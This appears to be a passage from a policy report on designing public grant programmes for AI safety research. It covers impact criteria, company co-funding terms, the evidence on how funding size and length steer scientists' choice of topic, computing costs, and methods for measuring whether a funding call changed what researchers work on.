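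The interviews are good evidence that some researchers felt pressure to exaggerate, but they don't show how often researchers did so, because Chubb and Watermeyer did not check proposals against results. Byrne did not offer figures either. Brauer, Björn and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact* that impact assessment has reshaped research itself, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure any such change.

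If all applicants exaggerate equally, the main harms are wasted time and some loss of trust, since the experiments stay the same. The harm is greater if reviewers believe the exaggerations, because the money then goes to whoever exaggerates most persuasively. An alignment researcher could promise to help prevent human extinction, which would outdo almost any other claim on the form, and a reviewer would have no way to check it before the grant ended.

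### Horizon Europe and broader impacts

Horizon Europe scores most proposals from 0 to 5 on each of excellence, impact and implementation. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on each and 10 in total. For innovation projects, which are closer to the market, impact counts for 1.5 times as much in the ranking.

Reviewers compare a proposal's expected impact with the outcomes officials wrote into the call. A proposal to test AI models for dangerous abilities would score well under a call aimed at safer AI products for European companies, but the same experiments might score lower under a call aimed at faster AI adoption. The European Research Council is part of Horizon Europe but judges proposals only on excellence, so researchers whose work has no obvious users can apply there instead.

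NSF's "broader impacts" test is looser. Since 1997, reviewers have judged every proposal on its intellectual merit and on its potential to benefit society. An applicant can point to benefits such as better public understanding of science, a trained workforce, national security or economic competitiveness. Most AI safety projects could easily meet the test, at least by training doctoral students.

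An administration can change which benefits it welcomes from research. Herbert (2025), in *Comment on "Politicizing science funding undermines public trust in science"*, preserved a slide deck on NSF's broader impacts test that he had downloaded in late 2024 in case it disappeared from government websites. Widening participation in science had long been an accepted way to meet that test, yet many of the grants NSF terminated in 2025 had that purpose.

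The best defence of all these rules is that taxpayers have no choice about paying for research, so researchers should at least be able to say who might benefit. A page of explanation is a small requirement for a £500,000 grant. Preparing it may also improve the work. For instance, a team building a safety test might talk to the people who would run it and learn that they have two days to do so rather than two months.

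This is a good reason to ask the question but a weaker reason to rank proposals by the answers, since nobody can reliably predict the effects of basic research. Funders could ask applicants to name likely users and explain how they would reach them, without scoring proposals higher for promising larger benefits.

### Why safety research can fail an economic test

A training method that reduced the yearly chance of a £10 billion AI accident in Britain from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would be worth an average of £10 million a year, far more than most research grants cost. But that is only about 14 pence for each of Britain's nearly 70 million people, so none of them would write to the funder in support. In most years they would see no difference, because the accident probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

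A company that adopted the method would pay the full cost but receive only a small part of the benefit. Much of the rest would go to people who had never bought its products. The company might even lose customers if the safer model was slower. Economists call the benefit to outsiders a positive externality, and it is a standard reason for governments to fund research that companies neglect. A funder that requires commercial interest excludes such research because companies neglect it, even though that neglect is a reason to fund it publicly.

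Avoided harm can count as an economic benefit. Governments justify flood defences by the damage they expect to prevent, which they estimate from decades of records on rainfall and river levels. AI safety researchers have no comparable record for the worst accidents they worry about, so their estimates depend heavily on judgement. An honest applicant would have to give a very wide range, which might look useless beside a rival's precise forecast of 200 new jobs.

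AI safety research would qualify much more easily under a security test than an economic one. Under Coburn's wording, a project on whether AI models help people make biological weapons would have qualified easily, but one on whether a hiring program treats women fairly would have needed an economic argument. Such a project could argue that employers lose money when they turn away good candidates, but that would leave out the main reason for doing the research.

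### Tools that companies will buy

Some safety research has paying customers. A bank that wants to use a chatbot, for example, will pay someone to check whether the chatbot will reveal account details. The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance, meaning tests and other checks on AI systems, and that they added about £1 billion a year to the economy, though most of them also sold other things. Large technology companies have also bought specialist firms. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses and was co-founded by a Harvard professor.

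A partner requirement would be easy for researchers in this part of the field to meet, and it could improve their work. A company can supply real failures, realistic users and engineers who know why a well-designed test won't run on their system, and it can adopt the result immediately.

Customers mostly pay to find the faults that would hurt them. A bank, for example, cares about leaked accounts and wrong answers, and much less about whether the underlying model could help a stranger attack a power station. A law could change that by making companies liable for such harms or requiring independent tests before release. Without such a law, a funder that relied on commercial demand would get plenty of research on product reliability but little on dangers to outsiders.

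### What company money does to research

Evidence from other fields suggests that company funding changes research, though not always by making it narrower. In *Industry Induces Academic Science to Know Less about More* (2010), James Evans studied academic research on the small laboratory plant *Arabidopsis* and the companies that supported this research. Companies cared less about theory than academics did. The academics who partnered with them, especially high-status scientists, moved away from confirming established theories and towards more speculative experiments. Government money tended to support concentrated work on shared problems.

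Whether that would be good for AI safety depends on the problem. Speculative experiments could reveal failures nobody had predicted. But alignment researchers also need theory, because a method that works on today's models is of limited use unless someone can explain why it should work on more capable ones.

Hanna Hottenrott and Susanne Thorwarth found a clearer downside in *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity* (2011), a study of 678 professors at 46 German institutions. Professors who got a larger share of their research budget from industry later published less, and their papers received fewer citations, but their patents received more. These professors may have moved towards useful applied work rather than become less productive, and industry may have chosen professors who were already heading that way.

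*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Tania Babina, Alex Xi He, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, deals with this problem better by studying researchers at American universities after federal funding for their narrow fields suddenly fell. The researchers partly replaced the lost money with private funding. They published fewer papers, particularly basic ones, and produced more patents, which were often of lower quality and more often owned by companies. They had not chosen the cuts, so the pattern is less likely to reflect their own preferences. But the study measured the combined effect of losing public money and gaining private money, whereas matched funding usually adds private money to public money.

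The closest evidence on choice of topic comes from health research. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and found that companies tended to favour questions about products they could sell. In nutrition, they might fund research on one ingredient rather than on whole diets. Similarly, an AI company could prefer research on a filter that makes its chatbot safer over research on whether the chatbot should be sold to children.

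None of these studies covers AI safety, where much of the research is about the companies that might fund it. The terms of a partnership therefore probably matter more there than in plant biology.

### How much control the partners had

Public programmes have handled company money quite differently.

| Programme | Partner's contribution | Say over selection | Say over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
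| Fairness in AI (NSF and Amazon) | Up to $10 million from Amazon, equal to NSF's share | None; NSF made the awards | No announced right to approve papers |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Money, computing power and private investment | Some funders could add their own scoring | Decided case by case |
| Alliance grants (Canada) | Usually cash and an active role in the project | No vote, but the researcher needs a partner to apply | Can ask for a limited delay |
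| Sovereign AI grants, commercial track (UK) | Ordinarily at least half the costs, from private sources | No stated role | No stated rule on papers |

NSF and Amazon announced the Fairness in AI programme in 2019 and planned to spend up to $20 million over three years. NSF ran the reviews and made the awards independently, so a researcher could propose to study bias in a kind of product Amazon sold, such as facial recognition software, without asking Amazon's permission. This independence mattered because researchers had just published an audit reporting high error rates for darker-skinned women in Amazon's system, and the company disputed the findings.

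Writing in *Nature* in 2019, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler argued that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process in return for a tiny fraction of the company's research spending. He had a point about reputation, since Amazon's name was on the programme however little control it had. But Amazon's money could pay for about as much fairness research as NSF's did. It is harder to know whether the researchers avoided questions that might annoy Amazon.

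The Alignment Project's terms are looser. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the first-round money. A selection board would make the final decisions, but some funders could add their own scoring, and UK AISI did not say which funders or what they would score. A company could therefore influence which projects it funds, although nothing in the rules shows that any company did.

The rules on publication were just as unclear. UK AISI said that any restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, and told applicants to check the requirements with the funder before releasing results. Projects with venture capital might face limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information. There are good reasons to hold back some results, such as a working method for making a model ignore its safety training. But researchers need to know in advance that a sponsor can't suppress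 a paper that reveals an embarrassing flaw in its model. Promising that company funders could delay publication briefly for security, but not block it, would have had little downside for the programme.

Grantees keep ownership of what they invent, but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. It is unclear from the published answers whether the companies in the coalition could receive this licence. The programme paid all eligible costs and did not require matched funding, so a team with no commercial partner could still apply.

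The same institute's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants let outside partners contribute cash or help in kind, but the institute made the final selection. These grants had firmer rules on openness. According to the UK AI Safety Institute, recipients had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings publicly and, unless UKRI agreed otherwise in writing, to release any software under an open-source licence.

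Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) launched Alliance grants in 2019 for university researchers who work with companies, public bodies or nonprofits. In the main version, partners contribute cash, and NSERC has typically added one or two dollars for each dollar they put in. NSERC chooses which proposals to fund, and its policy protects researchers' right to publish, though a partner can ask for publication to be delayed for a limited time so that a patent can be filed.

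A company still has a great deal of influence under these rules because it can decline to take part, and NSERC never sees the proposal if the researcher can't find another partner. A professor with a better way to stop a chatbot giving dangerous advice might find a partner within weeks, while one who wanted to show that chatbots are too dangerous for some uses might ask ten companies and get no reply. NSERC has reduced the problem by accepting public and nonprofit partners and by covering a larger share of the costs for some projects aimed at society's needs.

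The UK's Sovereign AI grants come closest to an ordinary industrial subsidy. Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026) offered £9 million in its first round, in grants of at least £1 million, for datasets and automated laboratories that British AI companies could use. Trust and assurance was one of its six focus areas, so a dataset for testing AI models could qualify. The fund's investment committee made the final decisions.

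The fund ordinarily pays up to 50 per cent of the costs of a commercial project, and all matched funding must come from private sources. It may pay up to 70 per cent if the project would not go ahead otherwise, the applicant asks for no more than it needs, and other organisations get broad access to the result. It can pay 100 per cent if the project is open to everyone and its creator will not exploit it commercially.

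For a small evaluation group, the choice of track could matter more than the score. The government could fund the whole of a £2 million set of tests for dangerous AI behaviour if the group gave the tests away. If the group planned to sell them, it would ordinarily have to find £1 million privately, or £600,000 at the higher funding rate. This seems sensible for safety research, because the government pays the full cost only when the public gets the benefit. But such tests may stop working once developers can train their models on them, and a group that kept its best questions secret to prevent this might struggle to meet the fund's open-access condition.

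## Setting the size, length and permitted costs of grants

A team might use £60,000 over six months to test existing AI models for a known fault, but with £600,000 over three years it could hire two people and try to work out why the fault occurs.

Funders set the size and length of grants partly to attract researchers to a topic and partly to let them take risks once they are working on it. Most of the evidence on whether this achieves either aim comes from American medical research.

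### The price of changing a scientist's topic

The NIH awards most of its grants through open competitions, in which scientists may propose almost anything related to health. It also sets money aside for particular topics through calls known as requests for applications. Scientists who dislike a call's topic can enter the open competition instead, so the calls show how much extra money it takes to attract scientists to a different topic.

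In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. NIH staff told Myers that they mostly chose topics on which the agency had few active grants. Congress also asked for work on particular diseases. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for instance, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous pathogens.

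Myers measured how far each call was from each scientist's existing work by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine had developed to find related articles. The algorithm gives each term a weight in each document, which rises with how often the document uses the term and falls with how common the term is elsewhere. To score the similarity of two documents, it multiplies each term's two weights together and adds up the results. If both documents use two terms equally often, but one term is 100 times rarer than the other, the rarer term adds 100 times as much to the score, so sharing "dengue" raises the score far more than sharing "patient".

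Consider a scientist whose latest paper tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Myers gives examples of what this person might do next:

| Distance from the Zika paper | Example of a next project |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation closer than average | Testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys |
| Average for an NIH application | Testing a DNA vaccine for a monkey immunodeficiency virus in rhesus monkeys |
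| One standard deviation further than average | A new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses |

The next step was to model who applied. The data covered about 140,000 scientists, each paired with the calls they could have answered, for a total of 20.2 million pairs. Scientists applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs.

A large sum attracts applicants, but it may also deter scientists who expect many rivals. To account for this, Myers first estimated each scientist's chance of applying from the money on offer, the similarity score and other features of the call. Myers then added up everyone else's chances to get the number of rivals each scientist should expect, and re-estimated the decision to apply with that number included.

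| One standard deviation more of | Extra applications per 10,000 pairs, ignoring rivals | Extra applications per 10,000 pairs, allowing for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the call | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Similarity to the scientist's past work | 16.2 | 17.5 |

These figures come from a version of the model that used papers from the previous five years. Allowing for rivals makes money look considerably more important, but similarity still matters about four times as much as money. Similarity matters most for the few scientists who are very close to a topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity is roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

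In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 per cent more expected funding changes similarity by about 1 per cent. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to make the Zika scientist as willing to work on the immunodeficiency vaccine as on the dengue vaccine. That is a lot of extra money for a small change of topic, since both projects test vaccines in the same kind of monkey.

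Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the figure of "an extra $1 million per year" from an early draft of the paper. The published abstract omits it. The draft also found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal, whereas the published paper is more favourable to directed research.

Scientists who applied to targeted grant calls had published about as many papers beforehand as those who applied to open competitions, with an average of roughly 17 as first or last author in both groups. Afterwards, the targeted applicants published more, averaging 10.3 papers compared with 9.0. These averages include unsuccessful applicants, so they do not measure the effect of a grant. Myers estimated that effect separately and found that targeted grants produced at least as many publications as open ones, with no statistically significant difference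 in journal prestige. Myers concludes that more productive applicants may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

Myers also found that winners' changes of direction lasted, which would be unlikely if they had only reworded their proposals. This matters because a text-based measure could mistake new wording for a new direction. However, if the NIH picks topics that scientists find dull or unpromising, part of the estimated fourfold price compensates them for working on those topics rather than for changing direction.

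### What the NIH result means for AI safety

The exact price of switching topics almost certainly differs in AI safety. One piece of equipment in a biology laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for a new topic. A machine-learning researcher who moves from image recognition to detecting deception can keep the same chips and most of the same software, and a game theorist may need almost no equipment. But both would still need to learn a new literature and risk being judged by people who don't know them.

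Researchers may also have planned their careers around their old subject. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), the biologist Brandon Ogbunu recalls that a prospective adviser told him to pick one virus family and then a related one, and "mapped out 10 years of my life".

Scientists respond to expected money, which depends on the odds of winning as well as the size of the grant. The average applicant to the Alignment Project had at most a 7.5 per cent chance of winning. If the fund spends its whole £27 million on the 60 winning projects, the average grant will be £450,000, so an application was worth at most about £34,000 on average. An economist who stayed in their own subject and had a one-in-four chance of an ordinary £200,000 grant could expect £50,000 on average.

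A funder could quadruple the expected value of applying by making grants four times as large or funding four times as many applicants, but both are expensive. It would probably cost less to shorten the distance between the funded topics and researchers' current work, as UK AISI did when it worded its list of alignment problems for several disciplines. Myers's results suggest that this may have attracted more newcomers than a larger maximum grant would have.

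### Long support that tolerates failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, supports biologists rather than particular projects. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time and was lenient at the first review. Those it did not renew got about two years of reduced support while they looked for other funding. An ordinary National Institutes of Health grant usually lasted three to five years and paid for a project described in advance. A scientist with poor results could lose it at renewal.

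*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from characteristics such as career stage and earlier publications, gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group, and compared how the two groups' work changed over time.

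| Type of paper | Howard Hughes scientists compared with similar NIH grantees |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1 per cent | 96% more |
| Papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited earlier work | 35% more |

The 96 per cent figure, which has become popular with people who want to reform science funding, comes from a count of highly cited papers. One scientist can write several of these, so the figure doesn't mean that the grants made scientists "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work", as an article quoted by the blog Nintil says.

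The Howard Hughes scientists' failures rose by about the same proportion as their papers, so their failure rate per paper hardly changed. The extra failures are therefore weak evidence that they took more risks. These scientists also changed research subjects more, judging by the keywords on their papers, which is better evidence of exploration.

Selection is the main problem with the study. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tries to find people who are about to do outstanding work, and its reviewers could consider unpublished results and colleagues' opinions. Azoulay and colleagues could match scientists only on what was in the records. If the reviewers chose well, the scientists they picked would have outperformed the others with any funder.

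Even if the support did cause the difference, it is hard to say which part of it mattered. Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that the Howard Hughes grants were larger as well as longer, and had fewer constraints. The prestige may also have helped by attracting better students.

Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effects of grant size and length by surveying professors at the 150 American universities and colleges that receive the most research money. They asked each professor how an imaginary grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made all professors feel less need to hurry, but made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Larger grants made professors more inclined to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more inclined to try something less related to it.

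Making a grant 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. These answers are hypothetical, and professors may not know how three more years of funding security would change their ambitions. These small effects are still compatible with the Howard Hughes study, because moving from a project grant to long-term personal support is a much bigger change.

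The professors also valued money far more than time. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as A^0.8 × D^0.2, where A is the amount and D the duration. A 1 per cent increase in the amount is therefore worth about four times as much as a 1 per cent increase in the duration. On average, professors would give up about $50,000 for an extra year. The formula implies that they would give up only about $21,000 for an extra year on the median real grant, which was $300,000 over three years.

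By the same formula, a professor would accept a grant 29 per cent smaller if it lasted 24 months instead of six. That figure is probably too low for grants this short, because the formula leaves out the time needed to hire someone or finish an experiment. It also describes people who expect to have other grants, and a researcher with no other income would presumably value extra time more.

### Which work fits the Alignment Project

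UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general, though neither range was a strict limit. Applicants used the same form for the whole coalition of funders, so they had to choose a project length when they might not know which funder would pay. One person at the institute's webinar asked about a range of four to 18 months, and the published answer did not correct it.

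The programme's limits on funding were more generous than its limits on grant length. It would consider exceeding its usual maximum of £1 million, and it would not penalise applicants for requesting a large sum if they could justify it.

These terms suit an existing team. Suppose three researchers have software for testing whether AI models hide their abilities. They could start within two weeks of signing, run the tests on six new models, and publish the results and code by the fifth month. They would have something to report at each milestone, and their university could cover their costs until the grant money arrived.

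A new doctoral student is a much worse fit for a 12-month grant. A British doctorate takes about four years, and the student may spend most of the first year learning the subject. The programme would pay for a student's work on the project while it lasted, but not for a full doctorate. It also excluded training and development, because it expected teams to have the skills already. A supervisor who used the grant to take on a student would need to find about three more years of funding elsewhere.

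Short grants are a serious limitation for a field that lacks people. In its review of earlier research, *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) gives long training as the usual explanation for why the supply of scientists responds slowly to demand. One study it discusses linked each 10 per cent rise in US government research spending to a 4 to 5 per cent rise in the wages of the scientists concerned, although later work on academic salaries did not find the same pattern. If AI safety is similar, some of the money from short grants will go towards raising the wages of researchers who are already trained, some of whom could earn more at an AI company anyway.

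Ambitious theoretical work falls somewhere in between. A mathematician might need six months to discover that an idea fails and another year to find a better one. Under the programme's rules, a team that could not complete its project would be reviewed, and the funders could then stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless there was a good reason. A negative result need not count as an incomplete project, and a sensible official would probably accept it, but the refund rule might still lead a researcher to choose a safer problem. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute offered nearly the opposite terms.

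Medical funders faced the same choice after the Second World War. The wartime programme had paid for quick solutions to specific problems such as malaria. Sampat's *Taking Stock* recounts that Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH's first grants, thought the drawback was that "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed". He promised scientists freedom from control and little paperwork. But the wartime programme had also led to mass-produced penicillin, so a government that thinks dangerous AI is close could reasonably prefer the wartime approach.

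Short grants have other advantages. ARIA dropped much of its Safeguarded AI plan because the field moved faster than its programme director had expected, and a funder with only six-month commitments could have changed course with little disruption. Shorter projects also let a fixed budget reach more teams, but they may lower the quality of the research. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* found that, for the same total funding, successful researchers with more separate grants published more articles but of lower average quality.

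### Payment in arrears and moving university

Like the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project normally paid monthly in arrears, though UK AISI would consider a single advance payment in exceptional cases. A team that spends £40,000 a month and is paid a month after each claim would spend £80,000 before the first payment arrives. A large university could easily cover that, but a six-person nonprofit might have to borrow or negotiate for the advance, and a late milestone could leave it unable to pay salaries.

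A government that pays grants in arrears does not need to recover money from a team that has collapsed or done no work. It could get most of that protection by paying small organisations quarterly in advance and withholding the next payment if something went wrong.

The rule that ended a grant when its lead researcher changed university matters more for longer projects. If one researcher in ten moved each year, about 5 per cent of six-month grants would end early, compared with 19 per cent of 24-month grants.

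### Paying for computing and access to models

UK AISI listed licences and access to software, datasets and computing as eligible costs. It would not pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ended, so a team could rent AI chips but probably not buy a rack of them. The programme also had a large computing budget with Amazon Web Services and other providers, and teams could ask for dedicated hardware if they needed it for safety or security. As of August 2025, officials had not yet explained how they would allocate Amazon's credits, so applicants could not easily tell how much cash to request for computing.

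Costs vary greatly with the type of experiment. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of text. Running text through a finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token. The table applies this rule to four experiments, assuming for illustration that a rented chip costs £2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

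| Experiment | Chip-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a 70-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens | 29 | £60 |
| Recording the internal activity of the same model on 1 billion tokens | 97 | £190 |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens | 29,000 | £58,000 |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens | 2.9 million | £5.8 million |

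Even allowing for mistakes and repeated experiments, a small grant can easily pay for dozens of experiments on a model that somebody else has trained. But a single training run to study how dangerous behaviour develops as a large model is trained could cost more than the Alignment Project's usual maximum grant. Academics therefore have a strong financial reason to study finished models, whatever the funding call's stated scope.

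Researchers can download an open-weight model, inspect its internal activity and keep the same version for years. With a company's closed model, they usually pay for each use and see only the output, which is enough for many evaluations but not for most interpretability research. The company may also withdraw the model halfway through a two-year project, which would make later results hard to compare with earlier ones. A grant can cover the usage fees, but it cannot oblige the company to give researchers deeper access.

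Public computing schemes can fill some of the gap. In January 2024, NSF and other US agencies opened a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers and teachers time on government and company computers. Its first call prioritized safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing and interpretability, and later calls covered a wider range of subjects. NSF also funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study the inner workings of large open models without running them on their own computers. This suits interpretability research, where many groups need the same expensive setup for a few hours at a time.

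The UK's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. In 2023 the government promised that its own AI safety institute would get priority access. The government's 2025 AI plan proposed expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030, with programme directors allocating computing time to national missions. Safety researchers outside the institute could benefit if a director chose safety as a mission. Otherwise they would have to compete with projects in drug discovery and climate modelling, whose benefits are easier to explain.

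When researchers must compete separately for computing time, they may win a grant in November and computing time the following April, or win only one of the two. A six-month project would fail if it had to wait five months for computing. Funders could avoid this by awarding money and computing together, as the Alignment Project set out to do.

### A budget for six months and for 24

This invented budget shows how a grant's length affects what it can buy. A professor wants one postdoctoral researcher to study how models learn to deceive. Each month of work costs £5,000 for salary, pension and employer's tax, £1,500 for overheads, £4,000 for 2,000 chip-hours and £500 for travel and small items. If the professor has to recruit someone, the job stays empty for the first three months.

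| | Six months, researcher already employed | Six months, new recruit | 24 months, new recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of work | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Salary costs | £30,000 | £15,000 | £105,000 |
| Overheads | £9,000 | £4,500 | £31,500 |
| Computing | £24,000 | £12,000 | £84,000 |
| Travel and small items | £3,000 | £1,500 | £10,500 |
| Total | £66,000 | £33,000 | £231,000 |

A month of work costs £11,000 in every column, but recruitment takes up half of a six-month grant and only an eighth of a 24-month one. The middle project would also fall below the Alignment Project's usual minimum of £50,000. Few good researchers would move city for a three-month contract, so the post would probably stay unfilled.

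UK AISI told applicants that they could add recruitment time to their plans, and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team needed to hire. A professor could therefore have asked for nine months, with three for hiring and six for the work. The new recruit would still have had to start looking for another job almost as soon as they arrived.

The longer grant would also let the postdoc train a model and see when deception appears. Its 42,000 chip-hours would cover one run of the 7-billion-parameter training experiment and leave 13,000 hours to analyse the result. The short grant's 12,000 hours, shown in the first column, would cover less than half a run, so the postdoc would have to look for deception in a finished model.

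### Matching the length to the research

In August 2026, NSF said its new calls would match "grant durations to the character of the research", with long awards for ambitious projects and rapid, short ones to test promising ideas. It also promised researchers more flexibility over award periods and less administration.

NSF has long had special grants of up to a year for urgent research and up to two years for exploratory work, but it now presents variety in the length of awards as a general principle. This would suit AI safety well. A group testing a newly released model could apply for a short award, while a group trying to explain why safety training sometimes fails on unfamiliar tasks could ask for one long enough to train students.

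Much depends on who decides how long each grant lasts. If officials fix one length for each call, applicants will still have to fit their projects to it. If reviewers decide, they may save the long grants for famous professors, since a five-year commitment to an unknown researcher looks riskier. Young researchers would then get the short grants, even though they have the least security and, unlike professors with tenure, may not be able to wait for the next grant.

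The survey by Myers and Tham suggests that modest changes in grant length will have little effect on what grantees study and a larger effect on who applies. NSF may be able to test this through its Office of Metascience, which it announced in October 2026 to study how researchers respond to new ways of reviewing and funding their work. NSF promised to share the office's experiments and findings. The office could select successful applicants whose projects would work at either length and randomly give half of them two-year grants and the other half four-year grants, with the same money per year. Neither the Howard Hughes study nor the survey could make that comparison with real grants.

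## Measuring what a call changed

A list of the projects a programme funded doesn't show how many would have happened anyway or were existing work under a new name. It also leaves out any rejected applicants who became interested in the subject while writing a proposal and started work on it without the money.

To measure additionality, an evaluator has to compare the research that followed a call with the research that would have been done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so evaluators estimate it from applicants who narrowly lost, fields the call did not affect, researchers' own earlier papers, or researchers' answers to hypothetical questions.

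### Applicants near the funding line

Howell and colleagues compared narrow winners with narrow losers among Air Force applicants, and Bol and colleagues did the same for Dutch early-career grants. An evaluator could apply this method to a safety call by waiting some years and then counting how much work each group had done on the call's topic.

The method assumes that officials did not move proposals they favoured above the funding cutoff. It accounts for other sources of funding, because if half the rejected applicants find another funder and do the work anyway, the gap between funded and rejected applicants shrinks accordingly. But it measures the effect only on borderline proposals. The best proposals might have found another funder more easily, so a programme's average effect could be smaller than the measured one.

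Small programmes also have too few borderline cases to measure a grant's effect reliably. The Alignment Project chose 60 of 101 shortlisted proposals, so comparing the ten just above the cutoff with the ten just below would give an evaluator only 20 teams. If eight of the ten funded teams and five of the ten unfunded teams later published on alignment, the evaluator couldn't confidently credit the grants, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about a third of the time.

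### Fields that a rule affected and fields it missed

An evaluator can also compare whole fields, as Furman, Murray and Stern did with stem cells and RNA interference. If papers on the call's topic rise from 100 a year to 180, and papers in the comparison field rise from 100 to 150, the evaluator attributes 30 extra papers a year to the call rather than 80.

This comparison assumes that the two fields would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That assumption is difficult to defend for AI safety, because NSF opened its programme three months after ChatGPT appeared, and it is hard to think of another field that ChatGPT affected as much but received no new safety money.

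Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got round this problem by combining the funding line with a comparison of fields. At the NIH, each review committee specialises in a scientific subject, such as cell signalling, and ranks proposals. The institutes mostly specialise in a disease, and each pays for proposals in order of those ranks until its money runs out. An institute that wants more work on cell signalling can't easily skip down the list to get it, so near the funding line some research areas get more money than others by luck.

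In Azoulay and colleagues' example, the cancer institute has ten proposals close to its funding line, each asking for $2 million. Five concern cell signalling and five concern tumour physiology. If chance decides which five are funded, each area should expect half of the $10 million it requested, or $5 million. Suppose two cell-signalling proposals and three tumour-physiology proposals win. Cell signalling then receives $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology $1 million more. They call this difference windfall funding.

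They calculated it for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific subject and year between 1980 and 2005, using the 25 proposals on each side of the line. Then they linked grants to papers, and papers to company patents. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents. Their count included patents in the area that did not cite any NIH-funded work, so it accounted for any cuts companies made to their own research when public money arrived. If those cuts had been as large as the NIH's increase, the estimate would have been about zero.

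The method is convincing, and the windfalls passed sensible checks. For example, an area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the next. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about zero to more than five patents, but a simpler analysis that did not rely on luck gave a similar estimate of 3.2. About half the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, so an evaluator who counted only work on the funded topic would have missed much of the benefit.

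For someone designing a call, the main limitation is that the windfalls came as a surprise after scientists had written their proposals, so nobody could change topic to get the money. Azoulay and colleagues also left out proposals that answered the NIH's targeted calls. They measured the effect of extra money after proposals are submitted, but much of what a safety call is meant to do happens earlier, when researchers decide what to propose.

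### Researchers' topics before and after

To find out whether a call changed what researchers study, an evaluator can compare their papers with the call's text. Mancuso and Broström (2023) did this in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* for 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. The foundation provided all 1,234 applications, 152 of which had won funding.

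They gave rare words more weight than common ones, much as Myers did with NIH calls, and then used software to group the words into 200 topics, so that a paper could resemble a call without using the same terms. They scored each researcher's papers from the five years before the call and the five years after it for similarity to the call. They compared applicants with researchers in Sweden who published in the same subjects but had not applied, matching the two groups on seniority, publication record and earlier similarity to the call.

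| Comparison | Difference in movement towards the call's topic |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.12 standard deviations more |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.12 standard deviations more |
| Winners against rejected applicants | No significant difference |

The last row complicates the view that grants steer science. Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives people ideas and contacts that they keep even if it is rejected. If so, a call can redirect researchers it doesn't fund. But people might also apply because they are already moving towards a subject, and matching on past papers can't fully rule that out. They acknowledge in the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), that they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

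Other countries give mixed results. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with money for a topic the funder had chosen changed their research more than those who had proposed their own topic, but both groups tended to drift back when the money ended. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, found no clear evidence of a larger shift under targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland, as it reports in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*

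Part of the difference may come from the programmes. RoRI found that funders describe schemes with very different aims and designs as "targeted", so an average over all of them could hide a few that worked. None of the three studies supports the idea that a single grant usually changes a researcher's direction permanently.

As with Myers's measure, new wording can be mistaken for new work. A researcher who added "alignment" to every abstract would seem to move towards the topic of an alignment call, even if their research hadn't changed.

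### Asking researchers

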